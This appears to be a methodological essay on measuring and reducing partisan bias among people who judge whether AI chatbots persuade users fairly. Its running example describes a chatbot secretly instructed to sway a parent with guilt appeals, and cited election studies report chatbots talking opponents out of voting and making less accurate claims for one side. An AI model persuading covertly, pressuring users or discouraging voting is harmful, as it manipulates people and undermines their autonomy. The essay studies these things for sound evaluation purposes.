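Martin's own prior beliefs should matter much less once he has the whole transcript, even if he has met many pushy advocates of police cameras and expects another. Suppose he expects 60% of chatbots that argue for the cameras to pressure users, while Priya expects 20%. They then read a passage that a chatbot that pressures users is 100 times as likely to produce as one that does not. By Bayes' theorem, Martin should now be 99% sure that this chatbot applied pressure, and Priya 96%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to three. If they still disagree widely about a passage that clear, their different expectations are a poor explanation.

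Prior beliefs can justify more disagreement when a passage is ambiguous. The line "Wouldn't you want someone looking out for her?" could be a sincere question or a guilt trip, so an assessor can properly rely on beliefs about the persuader to choose between the two readings. Assessors might also have different standards for how much pressure is acceptable.

### What a study should remove and what it should report

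Even a reasonable difference between assessors can be a problem for a study. If officers do check every match, Martin is wrong to distrust the chatbot, even if his reasoning was sensible. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot deceived people should correct his mistake, which they can do without accusing him of bias.

The simplest correction is to have fact-checkers settle any question of fact that has a reliable answer, such as how many arrests the neighbouring police force made and whether its officers check matches. Assessors can then use those findings, or leave accuracy aside and rate only the chatbot's conduct. If supporters and opponents of the cameras still disagree about whether the chatbot nagged Dana or concealed its purpose, the study should treat the difference as probable bias and try to remove it.

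Some facts will remain unsettled, and it would be wrong to force assessors to agree on them. Researchers can instead ask assessors, before they read the exchange, how probable they think its main claims are. They can then check whether people on opposite sides who gave similar probabilities also reached similar verdicts. If so, different prior beliefs may account for much of the gap in verdicts between the two sides. If a gap remains, it probably has another cause, such as motivated reasoning, different values or knowledge that the questions missed. This method may underestimate bias, because adjusting for prior beliefs also removes the effect of any wishful thinking that helped to form them.

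Disagreements about values also belong in the results. Whether it is fair to make someone feel guilty can depend on whether they are doing wrong, which fact-checking cannot settle. A single average score would hide both kinds of disagreement. It would be more informative to report, for example, that most assessors who thought the chatbot's central claim probable found its persuasion fair, while most who thought the claim improbable did not.

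## Measuring the bias by swapping the direction of persuasion

Priya and Martin disagreed about a chatbot that argued for police cameras. To learn how much of their disagreement depends on the side the chatbot took, a researcher needs a second transcript, in which a chatbot uses the same methods to argue against the cameras. In this swapped-direction design, assessors from both sides of the issue rate both transcripts, and the researcher compares their ratings.

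The experiments on nudges and on the protest video used much the same design, but no published study appears to have had assessors from both sides judge AI persuasion in both directions. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* covers only half of the design, because the campaign always opposed the participant's view. A researcher running the full design has to borrow from studies of other material.

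### Making two transcripts that differ only in direction

The issue should divide the available assessors fairly evenly, and an honest persuader should have a reasonable case on either side. Police cameras meet both conditions, but whether vaccines cause autism fails the second, because a chatbot has to say false things to argue that they do, and assessors should rate it lower for that.

The researcher then gives a chatbot the same instructions twice, changing only the position it has to defend. In the reversed version of Dana's conversation, the chatbot is secretly told to turn her against the cameras. It writes that police in a neighbouring town wrongly stopped forty people in three months, including a nurse on her way to work. Dana asks about criminals who might get away. The chatbot replies that officers can find wanted people by ordinary means, and adds, "Your daughter uses that station.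 Would you want the police stopping her over a computer's mistake?" Dana says she supposes she is against the cameras, then, and the chatbot tells her it's her call.

Dana has to be persuaded in both versions, because people judge influence partly by its outcome. Real people would not reliably be persuaded in both, so the researcher can write Dana's lines in advance, have a second AI model play her, or collect many real conversations and look for similar pairs. Real conversations are the most lifelike but the hardest to match.

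AI models may also be less willing to argue for one side than the other. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether its model would defend each of 60 British policy stances. In five of ten runs, the model refused to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". It complied every time after researchers changed the ending to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax". This fix was enough for a study of whether disclosure weakens persuasion. In a swapped-direction design, however, the softer wording would make one chatbot's position easier to defend, so the researcher would have to soften the opposite position too or drop the issue.

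Next, the researcher checks that the two versions match. Length and the number of factual claims are easy to compare, and a list such as Akbulut and colleagues' eight manipulative cues helps to compare the tactics. The researcher can also ask people from both sides to read the two versions together and say which is pushier. If the versions match, supporters of the cameras should pick the version against the cameras about as often as opponents pick the version in favour. If both groups mostly pick the same version, it probably is pushier. Deans-Browne and Singmann got unusually close to a perfect match by reordering the same sentences, but this is rarely possible with a conversation.

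### Measuring stances and assigning transcripts

Assessors should state their stance before they read anything, because a persuasive transcript might change it. Deans-Browne and Singmann's results suggest that asking first is safe. The question should be about the cameras, not party, since party is only a rough guide to what someone thinks of them. It also helps to recruit some assessors who have no clear stance.

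The researcher then randomly assigns half of the supporters to read the case for the cameras and half to read the case against, and does the same with the opponents. Random assignment makes the readers of the two versions alike on average, but supporters and opponents may still differ from each other in age, education or how much they know about policing. The experiment can therefore show that direction affects the two groups differently, but not that stance alone is the reason.

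### Estimating the myside effect

Suppose that left-leaning and right-leaning assessors rate the fairness of persuasion from 1 to 7, with these invented averages.

| | Left-directed transcripts | Right-directed transcripts | Gap in favour of own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left assessors | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Right assessors | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The myside effect is the average of the two gaps, (1.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.2 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect is 0.8 standard deviations, well above the average of about 0.5 in Ditto and colleagues' 51 experiments.

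A regression gives the same answer along with a measure of its uncertainty:

Y = β₀ + β₁S + β₂D + β₃(S × D) + a + t + e

Y is one assessor's rating of one transcript. S is the assessor's stance, coded −½ for left and +½ for right, and D is the transcript's direction, coded the same way.

- β₀ is the average of the four cells, 4.5.
- β₁ is how much higher right assessors rate transcripts overall. Both groups average 4.5, so it is 0, and neither group is stricter.
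- β₂ is how much higher right-directed transcripts score overall. They average 4.4 and left-directed ones 4.6, so it is −0.2.
- β₃ is the interaction, or how much the effect of direction differs between the groups. Right assessors rate right-directed transcripts 1.0 higher and left assessors rate them 1.4 lower, so it is 1.0 − (−1.4) = 2.4. The myside effect is half of this.
- a is the assessor's personal leniency, t is whatever makes one transcript better or worse than others with the same direction, and e is everything else.

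For a left assessor and a left-directed transcript, the equation gives 4.5 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 5.2, as in the table.

The interaction, β₃, is unaffected by overall differences between assessor groups or between transcripts. If right-wing assessors were all half a point stricter, or everyone found the right-directed transcripts a little clumsier, β₁ or β₂ would change but β₃ would not. Transcripts in both directions are needed because, with only the left-directed one, the difference between 5.2 and 4.0 could come from bias or from stricter right-wing assessors.

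The difference between the two groups' gaps is always −2 × β₂, here 0.4. Gaps of 1.4 and 1.0 could therefore mean that the left assessors are more biased, or that both groups are equally biased and the right-directed transcripts are slightly worse. Assessors without a stance can help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose they rate the left-directed transcripts 4.8 and the right-directed ones 4.6. The right-directed transcripts then seem 0.2 points worse, and after correcting for that, both groups favour their own side by 1.2.

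The neutral ratings would also separate favoritism toward one's own side from the penalty for the other side. Each group rates congenial transcripts 0.4 points above the neutral assessors and uncongenial ones 0.8 points below, so most of the bias would be a penalty for the other side. Neutral people are an imperfect baseline, because many are neutral for lack of interest and may read less carefully.

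Even a well-estimated myside effect can include reasonable disagreement about facts. The researcher should therefore run separate regressions for the ratings of accuracy, pressure and disclosure, and treat an effect on the pressure ratings as the clearest sign of bias.

### How many assessors and how many transcripts

The number of assessors needed depends mainly on how small an effect the study has to detect and on whether each person rates one transcript or two. The table gives approximate totals for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. The totals are for equal groups and, in the last column, an assumed correlation of 0.5 between each person's two ratings.

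| What the study has to detect | One transcript per assessor | One transcript from each direction per assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Myside effect of 0.5 standard deviations | 128 people | 32 people |
| Myside effect of 0.25 standard deviations | 504 people | 126 people |
| A remedy that cuts the effect from 0.5 to 0.25 | 2,016 people | 504 people |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Testing a remedy requires even more people, because the researcher has to estimate two myside effects and then the difference between them. A small pilot study could easily confirm that assessors are biased but have almost no chance of showing that a remedy works.

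A repeated-measures design, in which each person rates several transcripts, needs far fewer people because an assessor's leniency affects all of that person's ratings and cancels out of the comparison. But assessors may guess the study's purpose, since someone who has just rated a chatbot arguing for the cameras will notice an almost identical one arguing against them. A sensible compromise is to use several issues and never show anyone both versions of the same conversation. Martin might read the case for the cameras and then a case for the side he prefers on rent control. Tannenbaum and colleagues did something similar when they randomly paired nudges with political goals. The researcher should also vary the order and check whether the effect is about the same in each person's first rating, before any comparison was possible.

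Adding more assessors cannot make up for having too few transcripts. The myside effect is likely to vary from one matched pair to another, given how widely the effects in Ditto and colleagues' experiments differed. Suppose its standard deviation across pairs is 0.3, on the same scale as in the table. With four pairs, the standard error of the average can't fall below 0.3 / √4 = 0.15, however many people rate them, so the estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. With 36 pairs, the minimum standard error is 0.05. A study of one pair of transcripts about cameras, however good they were, couldn't show how large the effect is for other transcripts.

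### One version or both side by side

A researcher could also show Martin the two versions side by side and ask him to rate each. He would then see that both chatbots bring up Dana's daughter, and he might be embarrassed to call only one of them manipulative. I expect the myside effect to be smaller in this format.

That makes it a poor way to measure the bias in ordinary assessments, where people see one transcript and have to imagine its opposite. But it could be an easy way to reduce the bias. A developer judging a chatbot's case for a policy could generate the opposite case and show assessors both. The assessors might still agree with each other for a bad reason, such as giving both versions in each pair equal marks to look consistent. To catch this, a researcher could include some pairs in which one version is clearly more manipulative and see whether assessors notice.

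### Chatbots for opposing candidates

Swapping a name in the instructions does not guarantee that the two chatbots will behave alike. The clearest evidence comes from the election experiments that Waldron reported, in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*) had chatbots argue for opposing candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 and named the policy issue that mattered most to them (or, in half of the American conversations, the personal quality). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to promote one of the candidates. The researchers used the same instructions for both sides, apart from the names and details about the participant, and told the chatbots to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based".

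An AI model with access to the internet scored the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. The table shows how far apart the two chatbots' audiences ended up and how much less accurate the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate was. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard instructions.

| Candidates | Participants | Difference in preference (points) | Accuracy deficit on the right (points) |
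|---|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris or Donald Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | 22.5 |
| Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.3 |

In the American conversations about policy, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to Waldron. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, noted that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts, the difference in preference fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. The factual claims, the part of the transcripts that differs most in accuracy, therefore seem to account for much of the persuasion.

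The accuracy scores are reasonably trustworthy. On 207 news articles, a later version of the scoring model agreed more closely with the average of three professional fact-checkers (r = 0.79) than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (0.62). Changing the chatbot would not have closed the American gap. When the researchers had twelve other models write opening messages for 400 of the participants, the messages for Trump were again less accurate.

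Nobody has established why, though Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. Gordon Pennycook, a senior author on the experiments, told Waldron that the finding matches research in which social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left.

Lin and colleagues' regression implies that the American gap was largest at the start of a conversation, at about 35 points in the opening messages, and fell to about 9 by the end. A researcher who shows assessors only the openings to save reading time would be choosing the worst-matched part of the conversation.

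The conversations differ in other ways too. In the American experiment, the chatbots encouraged their candidate's supporters to vote and tried to talk opponents out of voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote makes no difference. Many assessors would object to that whichever candidate it helped. Researchers should therefore pair a conversation between the Harris chatbot and a Trump supporter with one between the Trump chatbot and a Harris supporter. But the two groups of voters cared about different issues, so the paired conversations will often cover different subjects.

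In a fourth experiment, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the chatbots for and against the proposal were closer in accuracy, with an estimated gap of about one point that was not statistically significant. Among people with moderate views, those who talked to the chatbot in favour ended up 23 points more supportive than those who talked to the one against. Choosing an issue like this may be the easiest way to get transcripts of similar accuracy, although one ballot measure is not enough to show which issues will work.

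### What unequal accuracy does to the estimate

If everyone noticed the less accurate transcripts and marked them down equally, the regression would account for the difference in β₂. The problem remains if the two groups react differently for reasons other than bias.

Suppose that all assessors would rate an accurate transcript 5.0, whichever side it takes, but the right-directed transcript contains a false claim. Left assessors are stricter about falsehoods in general and take off 1.0 point, while right assessors take off 0.2. The interaction is then (4.8 − 5.0) − (4.0 − 5.0) = 0.8, which gives a myside effect of 0.4 although nobody has favoured their own side. If the false claim had been in the left-directed transcript instead, the same assessors would have produced a myside effect of −0.4. Matching the transcripts therefore matters even though the interaction removes differences in quality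 that affect all assessors' ratings equally.

One response is to show assessors fact-checkers' findings next to each claim without changing the chatbot's words. This takes a lot of work, and the transcripts remain unequal, so assessors with different standards will still react differently.

Factual claims are also hard to separate from judgments. The scoring model gave 25 out of 100 to a paragraph that credited Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with economic growth, partly because the paragraph ignored trends that had begun under Obama. That objection concerns what the paragraph left out and what caused the growth, and partisans disagree about both. A referee of the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, asked whether saying that Trump had managed the COVID response well would be a factual claim at all.

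Assessors may not accept the fact-checkers' findings, either. Lin and colleagues asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans how far they agreed with the model's evaluations of 80 statements from the American experiment. Average agreement was above the midpoint for every statement, and 4.37 out of 6 overall. But the overall average could be the same if Democrats averaged 5.4 and Republicans 3.3, so it doesn't show whether the parties agreed. Splitting the answers by the assessor's party and the candidate the chatbot supported would come closer to a swapped-direction study of AI persuasion than anything published so far, although assessors were asked whether the evaluation was right, not whether the persuasion was fair.

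A researcher can instead pair only transcripts with similar accuracy scores. This is easy with thousands of conversations to choose from, but the pairs may be untypical. If most of one side's transcripts contain serious errors, the accurate ones selected are a poor guide to what assessors will usually see. Transcripts with equal scores can also have different faults, since one might contain a single invented claim and another a string of small exaggerations.

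Rewriting gives the most control. An editor can replace the false claims with true ones, or add an equally serious falsehood to the other side. A referee suggested adding or removing misinformation to learn how it affects persuasion, and this would also show whether assessors forgive a falsehood more readily when it helps their own side. But the edited text is no longer what a chatbot wrote, and the target's replies may stop making sense if the claim they respond to is gone. Editors also have stances, and one who opposes the cameras might replace a false argument for them with a weak true one, so people on both sides need to approve each edit.

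Whether to rewrite the transcripts depends on the purpose of the study. To measure bias in assessors, I would rewrite them and accept the loss of realism. To find out how fairly chatbots persuade people in practice, it would be wrong to correct the chatbots' errors, because a chatbot that misleads people deserves a worse verdict. A research group could give the same assessors both kinds of transcript and check whether those who favour their own side most on the rewritten ones also disagree most about the originals.

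### Paired prompts as a source of material

AI developers produce a large amount of roughly matched text when they test their models for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for help with the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican health care policy. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refused. On the main measure, even-handedness, scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's two models at 94% and 95%.

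The prompts are public, and those that ask for an argument or a persuasive essay suit a study of persuasion better than those that ask for jokes and stories. Most of the prompts concern American politics. Each produces a single answer rather than a conversation, so a researcher would have to use it as an opening request and continue from there.

A pair can pass the test and still be poorly matched. The main grader agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was notably more persuasive or clearer. That error is tolerable when testing whether a model helps both sides, but in a swapped-direction design it would give one side a stronger case.

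OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is less suitable. It uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader scores each answer separately for signs of bias. Models are supposed to answer slanted questions objectively, so a model that does well will produce very little persuasion. The slanted questions also aren't mirror images. On the border, the liberal one is about children who die seeking asylum, and the conservative one is about why the military isn't there. The slanted questions could still serve as opening lines for simulated users with strong views.

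A newer test, from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is much stricter about wording. The researchers paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. An AI judge then compared the answers on 38 manipulative techniques, including cherry-picking and using extreme examples to represent a whole group. None of the leading models they tested scored above 47.4% for rhetorical consistency. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on this measure and 90% on Anthropic's pairs, so a model can help both sides about equally and still write quite differently for each.

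Some of that difference may be justified, because Islam and Christianity have different histories and fair criticisms of them need not have the same structure. A swapped-direction study can avoid this difficulty by pairing arguments for and against the same subject, such as socialism, so that both texts draw on the same history.

Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat the two sides alike. This raised its rhetorical consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%, which is better than the larger models but still far too low to produce matched pairs reliably. A researcher could have a model write ten versions of each argument and keep the two that match best. If an AI judge chooses them, its political leanings can affect which pairs count as matched, so people from both sides should check at least a sample.

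## Hiding the stance from assessors

A swapped-direction study measures myside bias but doesn't reduce it. Stance blinding is meant to prevent it by removing from a transcript whatever tells assessors which side the chatbot argued for. If Martin doesn't know that the chatbot argued for police cameras, his opposition to them can't affect his view of its methods. This may work, since liberals and conservatives rated nudges similarly when Tannenbaum and colleagues gave them no partisan cue. But a conversation about police cameras is full of clues to the chatbot's side, so it is harder to make neutral than a description of a nudge.

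### Outcomes, party names and the identity of the chatbot

The easiest thing to hide is whether the persuasion worked. A researcher can delete the reply in which Dana says she supposes she is in favour, and keep the chatbot's "It's your call", which is evidence about its conduct. Her earlier replies have to stay, because assessors need to see an objection to tell whether the persuader ignored it.

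Party names are also easy to delete, and they can matter a lot when a text is vague. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) removed the party names from 200 statements on immigration in Austrian election manifestos, then gave each statement a randomly chosen party name or none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could seem to come from the Greens, the far-right Freedom Party or one of two parties nearer the centre. Ten coders classified the statements as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

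*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reanalysed the codings. The Greens' name made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, the Freedom Party's name made them more likely to call it negative, and the other two names had no detectable effect. The coders were not necessarily favouring their own side, since anyone who knows the Greens' record can reasonably guess what they mean by "modern". But their task was to classify the statement, and they seem to have relied on the name mainly when the wording was ambiguous. The line about Dana's daughter is similarly ambiguous.

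Party labels may matter less in fuller texts. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, showed 12,177 Americans versions of 70 real news articles with and without the parties' positions. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinions about the policies. Deleting a party's name from a long transcript may likewise change little because assessors have so much else to react to.

The name of the AI system is another label. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and the researchers told ChatGPT to talk them out of it without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read a general caution that AI systems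 can be biased. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these two groups also read facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

Participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a message, by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. The warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28% respectively (95% confidence interval for the longer one, 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the belief completely dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the longer warning. The general caution made no detectable difference, and the effect of the partisan warnings did not differ reliably between Democrats and Republicans.

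Participants who read the longer warning also rated the chatbot as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Rating persuasiveness is closer to an assessor's task, but these participants were the targets of the persuasion. The warning also led them to write more and argue back more, so the chatbot may really have made a poorer case to them. A warning about slanted training data is also a fair reason to be careful. Still, DiGiuseppe and Robison could present the same model as leaning left to one person and right to another using only factual material. An assessor who sees a chatbot's name may be influenced by whichever of these reputations they have heard. A researcher can avoid this by calling every system "the assistant". If it matters whether the user knew who ran the system, the researcher can state whether they knew without naming the company.

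### One passage, four ways of hiding the issue

The issue and the side are much harder to hide. Suppose the chatbot's message to Dana reads, "An officer checks every match before stopping anyone. Your daughter uses that station. Wouldn't you want someone looking out for her?" A researcher could delete the revealing words, replace the issue with a placeholder, move the conversation to an issue few people have a stance on, or have one group list the tactics for another group to judge.

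| Method | What the assessor reads | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "(Deleted.) Your daughter uses (deleted). Wouldn't you want (deleted)?" | The mention of a child and the form of the question | The claim, and what the question was about |
| Placeholder | "A trained person reviews every decision under Measure X. Your daughter is affected. Wouldn't you want someone looking out for her?" | The reassurance, the appeal to a parent and the leading question | Whether the claim is true and how large the danger is |
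| Substitute issue | "An engineer checks every barrier at the new level crossing. Your daughter uses that crossing. Wouldn't you want someone looking out for her?" | The same tactics, with concrete detail | The real facts and stakes |
| Separate coding | "Answers a worry with a factual claim. Mentions the person's child. Asks a question that invites one answer." | A list of tactics | Tone, and anything the coders missed |

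The researcher can quickly check these edits against the reversed transcript, in which the chatbot argues against the cameras. Its matching line is "Would you want the police stopping her over a computer's mistake?" After redaction, the two versions look almost the same, as the researcher wants. With a placeholder, the original still describes a measure that protects the daughter, and the reversed version describes one that might harm her. Someone who follows the news could guess that the original is about security and the reversed version is about civil liberties.

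Placeholders may also lead assessors to imagine an issue of their own. If Priya assumes Measure X is a vaccination programme and Martin assumes it is a curfew, they are judging different conversations, and each may have a stance on the issue they imagined. A substitute issue avoids this because everyone reads about the same level crossing. However, a remark about a child's safety might be apt for a level crossing but a scare tactic for cameras, so a verdict on the substitute may not apply to the original conversation.

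Separate coding hides the most from the final assessors, but the coders still see which side the chatbot took. If a coder who dislikes the cameras records "appeal to fear" where another would record "mentions the person's child", the final assessors inherit the bias without being able to detect it. Coders should work from a version without party or company names and use words that imply no criticism to record what the persuader did. AI coders need the same precaution, because the models that Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested on the Austrian statements reacted to party names more strongly than the human coders did.

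### Testing whether assessors can guess the side

Blinding has worked only if assessors can't tell which side the persuader took, so the researcher should ask them to guess. If half the transcripts argue for each side, guessing at random gives 50% correct answers. With 200 independent guesses, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, and a score of 57% or more would be good evidence that assessors can detect the side. With 40 guesses, the standard error is about 8 points, so even a score of 60% would be weak evidence. People who guess about the same transcript will tend to pick up the same clue, so it helps to spread the guesses over many transcripts.

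The rate of correct guesses expected by chance is not always 50%. In a large trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reported in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) removed names and institutions from 1,200 grant applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists. Reviewers who guessed an applicant's race were right 70% of the time. Answering "white" every time would have been right about 67% of the time, so the 70% figure does not by itself show that blinding failed.

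It is more informative to compare the guesses for the two groups.

| Version of the application | Guessed "Black" when the applicant was Black | Guessed "Black" when the applicant was white | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 2% | 56 points |
| Redacted | 28% | 2% | 26 points |

If reviewers had known nothing, the difference would have been zero. Redaction removed about half of the information about race. In 22% of reviews of redacted applications, the reviewer could name the applicant or the research group. A researcher can do the same calculation for transcripts by taking the share of assessors who guess "for the cameras" when the chatbot argued for the cameras and subtracting the share who guess it when the chatbot argued against them.

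Assessors should have to guess the stance even if they feel unsure, and then say how confident they are. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) describes three computer science conferences that asked reviewers to guess who wrote anonymous papers. Between 70% and 86% of reviews contained no guess. Among the rest, 72% to 85% named at least one author correctly. These figures don't show how many of the reviewers who gave no guess had a good idea but didn't share it.

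If the researcher asks assessors to guess the persuader's side before the rating, they start to think about sides. If the researcher asks afterwards, the rating can influence the guess. Martin might find a persuader pushy and conclude that it must have been arguing for the cameras, because he thinks their supporters behave that way. Priya might conclude the opposite from the same text. Together they would score 50%, as if the blinding had worked, although each had a side in mind. The researcher can check for this by splitting the guesses by the assessors' own stance, and can have a separate group guess the side without rating anything.

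### What blinding has achieved in other fields

No trial appears to have tested whether blinding assessors reduces political bias in their judgments of whether persuasion was legitimate. The closest evidence comes from peer review and expert testimony, where the suspected bias concerns race, reputation or which side is paying the expert.

In the NIH trial, three reviewers scored each original application and three others scored the redacted version. White applicants scored 0.20 standard deviations better than a matched group of Black applicants on the originals and 0.10 better on the redacted versions. With randomly chosen white applicants instead, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.15. The evidence that redaction narrowed the gap is mixed. The test that Nakamura and colleagues registered in advance, which used the matched groups, was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), but the secondary test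 was.

The gap narrowed because white applicants' scores got worse, while Black applicants' scores hardly changed. Reviewers may have stopped giving credit for famous names and institutions, which would mean the blinding worked. Or redaction may have damaged the applications of established scientists, who had expected reviewers to trust their methods because of their names. A study of transcripts could have the same ambiguity if editing made the chatbot's case harder to follow. Assessors with no stance can help, because if their ratings also change after the editing, it has done more than hide which side the chatbot argued for.

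The work was also slow. Each application took two to eight hours to redact and another two to four to check. A chatbot conversation is much shorter, but the researcher has to disguise the argument as well as the names.

Expert witnesses are a closer parallel, since they judge evidence for one side of a dispute. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders and misled them about who had hired them. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. So knowing the side can greatly affect judgments, even those of professionals using standard instruments.

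Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, tested whether hiding the side helps. They gave 580 members of scientific societies a problem about a theft. Software had identified the defendant as one of the people who used a stairwell. It recognised 99% of those who had used it and wrongly flagged 11% of those who had not, and only 10% of the people in the building had used it. The probability that the defendant used the stairwell is therefore

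0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.11) = 50%

The researchers told some participants that the prosecution had hired them as experts, told others that the defence had, and blinded the rest by not telling them which side had hired them. Among those who answered without help, the average answer was off by 34.8 points for the prosecution's experts, 32.6 for the defence's and 33.6 for the blinded experts. Over the whole experiment, the prosecution's experts did slightly worse than the defence's, but the blinded experts were not reliably better than either.

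Blinding can only remove errors that come from knowing the side, and few of the errors here did. About 88% of the unaided answers were wrong, mostly because people mishandled the probabilities. Telling participants the answer agreed on by a panel of experts helped more than blinding, though it may have worked by social pressure. Wong and colleagues also suspect that one sentence about an imaginary employer was too weak to make people partisan. Assessors of a transcript about abortion or immigration need no prompting to take a side, so blinding might help them more.

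A compromise is to hide the stance at first and reveal it later. At a theoretical computer science conference in 2023, reviewers submitted their reviews without knowing the authors' names, then saw the names and could revise. Shah analysed 451 reviews by reviewers who had not been able to see anyone else's review first. The overall score changed in only 32 of them (7.1%), and the changes were unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers who said they already knew who the authors were changed their scores about as often as those who had no idea, so some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the names.

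With transcripts, this procedure would measure bias as well as limit it. If supporters of the cameras raise their fairness ratings after learning the side and opponents lower theirs, the difference is a myside effect within the same people. Some assessors should reread the blinded version instead, to show how much rereading alone changes ratings. Even if few ratings change, the assessors may still be biased, because people like to stand by what they have already written.

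### Checking facts and judging tactics separately

An assessor who reads about Measure X can't tell whether the chatbot lied, whether Dana's daughter was relevant or what the chatbot left out. Under full blinding, assessors can therefore judge mainly pressure and disclosure.

Bad reasoning can also depend on a premise the persuader never states. Skeptical Science's *New Publication* summarises an analysis by Flack and colleagues, who found fallacies in the hidden premises of 91% of the misleading climate change claims they examined. Martin questioned one such premise when he asked how many of the forty people the police would have caught anyway. A blinded assessor might think of that question but could not answer it.

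Assessors can't check a chatbot's claims if the issue is hidden from them, but a two-stage procedure partly makes up for this. First, fact-checkers receive a list of the chatbot's claims, mixed with claims from conversations that argued the other side. They mark each claim as true, false or unsettled and note any missing facts that a person would need to decide on the issue, but they don't rate the chatbot. Then other assessors judge the chatbot's conduct by reading the conversation with the issue replaced by a placeholder and the fact-checkers' findings shown beside each claim.

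Suppose the fact-checkers find that officers are supposed to check every match but skip one in ten. The second group then reads that the persuader answered the person's main worry with an unqualified claim that is true nine times out of ten, and gave no figure for how often the measure goes wrong. They can judge whether that was fair without knowing that the measure involves cameras. Priya would learn about a weakness she might have overlooked, and Martin would learn that the claim was mostly right.

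The first stage still needs protection from bias, because fact-checkers see the issue and have views on it. They usually have less room for opinion when judging whether a claim is true than when judging whether an omission matters, so the researcher should have people from both sides approve the list of omissions. Blinding also hides facts that assessors need to judge some emotional appeals. To decide whether it was right to make Dana worry about her daughter, they have to know how dangerous the station is and what the cameras would do about it. The researcher could have a separate group judge emotional appeals with the issue visible, and report their ratings apart from the blinded ones.

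### When the stance stays visible

Blinding some transcripts would destroy too much of their content, so the researcher has to rely on instructions. Asking assessors to consider the opposite possibility works better than asking them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the two approaches in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite possibility or gave them materials that made it more salient. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

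A request to be fair presumably does little for people who think they are already being fair. Priya sees nothing wrong with her rating of the chatbot, but if the researcher asks, "Would you give the same score if the chatbot had used this line to argue against the cameras?", she has something specific to do. The success of the materials also supports showing assessors both versions side by side. Some bias may well remain, since the experiments show only that considering the opposite worked better than asking for fairness. Neither experiment was about the fairness of persuasion.

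A newer approach is to warn people about bad reasoning. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* (2025), a preprint, reports three preregistered studies with 3,000 participants in total. The researchers independently varied whether arguments about climate change were logical and which side they supported. In neutral contexts, participants' prior beliefs dominated their judgments, and partisanship and logic had smaller effects. In the third study, brief warnings that an argument might contain a fallacy made participants better at telling weak arguments from strong ones.

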